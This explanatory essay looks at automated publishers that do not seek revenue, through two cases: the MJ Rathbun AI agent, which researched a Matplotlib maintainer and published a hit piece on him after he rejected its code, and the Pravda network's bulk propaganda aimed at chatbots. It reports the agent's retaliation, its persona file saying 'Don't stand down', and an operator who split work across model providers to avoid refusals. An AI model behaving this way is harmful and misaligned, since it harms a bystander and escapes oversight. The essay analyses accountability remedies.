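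Making platforms responsible is quicker, because a government can easily find Baidu or Google and either company has money to lose. China has gone furthest with this approach, and its experience suggests that the design of the duty matters. Suppose a platform receives 9 million posts a day, 10% of them AI-generated. If its detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, it will falsely label 81,000 posts a day. If the government punishes missed AI posts but not false labels, the platform has a reason to flag even more posts. Limits on both error rates, tested on posts of known origin, would give it a reason to avoid false labels too.

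## Automated publishers that do not seek revenue

Most of the penalties described so far work by making automated publishing unprofitable, so they have little effect on a publisher that never expected to make money. In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of automated articles a year that few people read, probably in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Stopping such a publisher means getting the content taken offline, persuading AI companies to keep their models from writing or repeating it, or finding the person responsible.

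### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, had found a possible speed improvement and written it up as a practice task for newcomers. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh closed the submission because he had meant the task for people.

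According to the agent's log, published as Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while the agent's own change offered 36%. It wrote an article accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on GitHub Pages, GitHub's web hosting service, and linked to it under the closed request. The log lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons the agent recorded.

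The comparison missed the purpose of the task. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he wrote up the task to help a beginner learn, even though this took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the type of computer, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story with quotations from him that an AI had made up. The site withdrew its article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because the publication had a reputation to protect and readers knew whom to blame, whereas nobody knew who ran the agent.

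### How much oversight the agent had

GitHub's activity records show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the article about eight hours in. Shambaugh reasonably takes this as evidence that the agent was running by itself, but a person could still have given it a single instruction to write the article.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on the internet through its own accounts. The agent had scheduled jobs for finding projects, writing code and checking replies. The operator said they gave it "very little guidance", mostly in short messages such as "Respond how you want", and denied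 ordering the article or reading it before publication. If that is true, the agent was a content agent in the full sense, at least when it wrote about Shambaugh.

The operator had reason to play down any involvement, and nobody has confirmed the account, but Shambaugh finds it believable. The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality, which the agent could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". An operator who wrote those instructions bears some responsibility for a belligerent article even without ordering one.

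The operator let the agent run for six more days after the attack, then apologised. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent's profile announced an indefinite end to its activity and that the operator deleted the virtual machine it ran on.

### Who could have stopped it

Google could have hidden the article from searches for Shambaugh's name. That would have addressed one of his main worries, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), that a person who found the article might ask him about it but another AI agent might not. But Google's rule on scaled content hardly fits a single article, and readers reached it through the link on GitHub without searching.

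An ad network could not have done anything about the article, because it didn't depend on advertising. The agent did have some interest in money, though. Its profile page, *About MJ Rathbun*, mentions exploring ways to earn cryptocurrency to pay for more computing.

GitHub had the most power, because it hosted the pull request, the comment and the article. A web host is usually easy to replace, but this agent's purpose was to contribute to projects on GitHub. A ban would have stopped that work, at least until the operator opened another account. However, Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online so that the evidence would stay public.

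The companies that supplied the language models were in a weaker position because the operator switched between models from several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent did. One company might have seen only a request to summarise a programmer's public work, which is harmless by itself. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their own websites, but an operator can run an open model on a home computer, where no company can refuse the request or close the account.

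A defamation claim would have faced several obstacles. In its log, the agent accused Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity", and American law generally protects such opinions. It also generally protects hosts such as GitHub from liability for what their users publish, so a victim has to sue the author or operator. A victim who doesn't know the operator's name can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub, the server company and the model providers to hand over their records. The operator presumably paid for some of these services, so the records might have identified them, even though Shambaugh couldn't trace the agent himself and called it untraceable.

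Even if the operator had been found, the outcome of a defamation suit would still have been uncertain, because in the United States a private person usually has to show at least carelessness. The operator could say that the agent wrote the article and nobody read it first, while the victim could argue that publishing unread articles about real people is itself careless. The operator's conduct in the six days after the attack would be harder to excuse, since the operator knew by then what the agent had done.

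### The Pravda network's output

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the network uses software to collect material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translate it into more than 80 languages and publish it on more than 150 websites.

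The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the Pravda network publishes at least 3 million articles a year. A NewsGuard audit archived by the AI Incident Database cites the project's figure of 3.6 million for 2024, which is almost 10,000 a day, or about 66 a day for each of 150 sites. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* cites a total of more than 3.7 million articles from a dashboard that tracks the sites.

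These figures include copies of the same story, so the number of separate stories is much smaller. On February 3, 2026, for example, 20 of the sites reported that Ukraine's president had described a "catastrophic" military situation in a call with Belgium's prime minister. They cited a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never happened.

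Few people seem to visit the sites. *Pravda network*, an encyclopedia article, gives their average traffic as 31,000 visits a month in November 2023, which would bring in $155 a month at the $5 per 1,000 visits assumed earlier. Generating 3.6 million pages of 1,100 words with Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about $20,000 a year, and many of the network's articles are much shorter. At that price, a campaign that serves a government can easily do without advertising.

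DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. Its articles could reach a model through training data or when a chatbot searches the web for an answer. DFRLab found the articles in Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data, and saw signs that models had absorbed some of them. These findings make influence through training plausible but don't show how often it changes an answer.

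### Do chatbots repeat it?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit carried out the following month, found a rate of 5%. The audit put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim, 34 cited a Pravda site, and only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

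The type of question made a large difference:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects about which reliable sources have published little, known as "data voids". They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. *Link by link*, by the research group ISD, also found that popular chatbots rarely cite the network.

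The audit is good evidence that the network has not corrupted chatbots in general, but weaker evidence that the network's strategy has failed. A publisher that produces 10,000 articles a day in dozens of languages will be the only source on some subjects, and this may be its aim. The researchers accept that people can create data voids deliberately. Reporters seldom write about invented places, so a person who asks about an invented laboratory in Armenia will find few reliable articles.

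The audit also had only three questions on well-known claims, and it tested models from April 2025 that their makers have since replaced. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so the choice of search system may matter as much as the amount of propaganda. Thirty answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support a falsehood. About two thirds of these warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation outlets or campaigns, though only one called the Pravda site itself a source of disinformation. The other third were less helpful because they presented the site's claims as part of "conflicting reports".

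### What can be done about the network

Removing the sites from a search index would hurt the network more than it would hurt an ordinary site with so few visitors, because AI answers often draw on the same index. Google's results already omit the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, according to DFRLab. But if Google removed the network's sites, Copilot would be unaffected because it relies on Microsoft's Bing, and the sites' pages would remain in Common Crawl.

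Closing an ad account would achieve little. Suspending the network's domain might achieve more, at least for a while, because in 2024 the network moved many of its sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com. If the registrar suspended that domain, all of those sites would lose their addresses at once. The network could move to a new domain, as RT did when it registered a substitute in March 2022, the month the EU banned it. RT's substitute still works in the EU. But a new Pravda domain would start without the links that other websites have given the old one. ISD found hundreds of pages that link to the network, and DFRLab found such links on Wikipedia.

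AI companies could exclude the network's known addresses from both training data and searches. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports NewsGuard's objection that new sites keep appearing and that the same claims are available from the outlets the network copies. Blocking would still be worthwhile if it led the chatbot to report that it had found no reliable source. The peer-reviewed audit similarly recommends that search engines issue a warning, which chatbots would pass on to users, when there is little good information on a subject.

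Defamation law is of little use here, because most of the articles make claims about a war rather than about a person who could sue. The EU has used sanctions instead. In July 2025, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* listed Yevgeny Shevchenko, Tigerweb's founder. *Russian hybrid threats*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms that the EU also listed the company. Such a listing freezes assets in the EU and bars people there from providing funds, so it has little effect on someone with no assets or customers there.

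The sites were still publishing in April 2026. EU countries are responsible for blocking websites, and their internet providers mostly block a banned site by refusing to look up its address. Users can get around this with a different lookup service. UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU sanctions, Kremlin propaganda remains online across Europe, investigation finds* describes a test in which ISD tried to reach the banned Russian site Lenta through a German provider. The provider blocked three lookups, but two others went through a Russian server and succeeded.

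### Tying an agent to a person

A legal penalty works only if a court can identify and reach the person responsible. The operator of the Matplotlib agent has not given a name but may live somewhere with an effective court, so better identification could help. It would add almost nothing in Shevchenko's case, because the EU already knows his name but can't make him shut down a company in Crimea.

In February 2026, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners, make their operators liable and require platforms to enforce these rules. He left the details open. GitHub could, for instance, require anyone who runs an agent to register it under a verified name, which GitHub would disclose only to a court. The disclosure laws discussed earlier would not have been enough, because MJ Rathbun openly presented itself as an AI agent but readers did not know its owner's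 name.

The obvious way to avoid registration is to pretend the account belongs to a person. GitHub would then have to recognise agents by their behaviour. Fifty-nine hours of activity without a break is a strong clue, but an operator could easily schedule a pause every night.

Shambaugh used a simpler check, asking anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This proves control of an account without revealing the owner's name, so it can expose a false claim of ownership but can't identify anyone a court could summon.

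Britain's Defamation Act 2013 suggests another approach, which doesn't require anyone to detect AI. When a victim can't identify the author of a post, the website can keep its legal defence by forwarding the complaint and removing the post unless the author supplies a name and address. An agent's operator would have to come forward or have the article removed. A human whistleblower with a good reason to stay anonymous would face the same choice, which is a serious drawback of applying such a rule more widely.

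Liability could also make operators more careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose one article in 100,000 defames someone, and the operator has to pay $50,000 each time. The expected cost is 50 cents an article, which is ten times the five cents assumed earlier for generating a page but less than the $2 for human review. If one article in 25,000 were defamatory, the expected cost would reach $2, and a review that caught every such article would save as much as it cost. But if victims could identify only one operator in ten, the expected cost would fall to 20 cents, and skipping the review would again be much cheaper.
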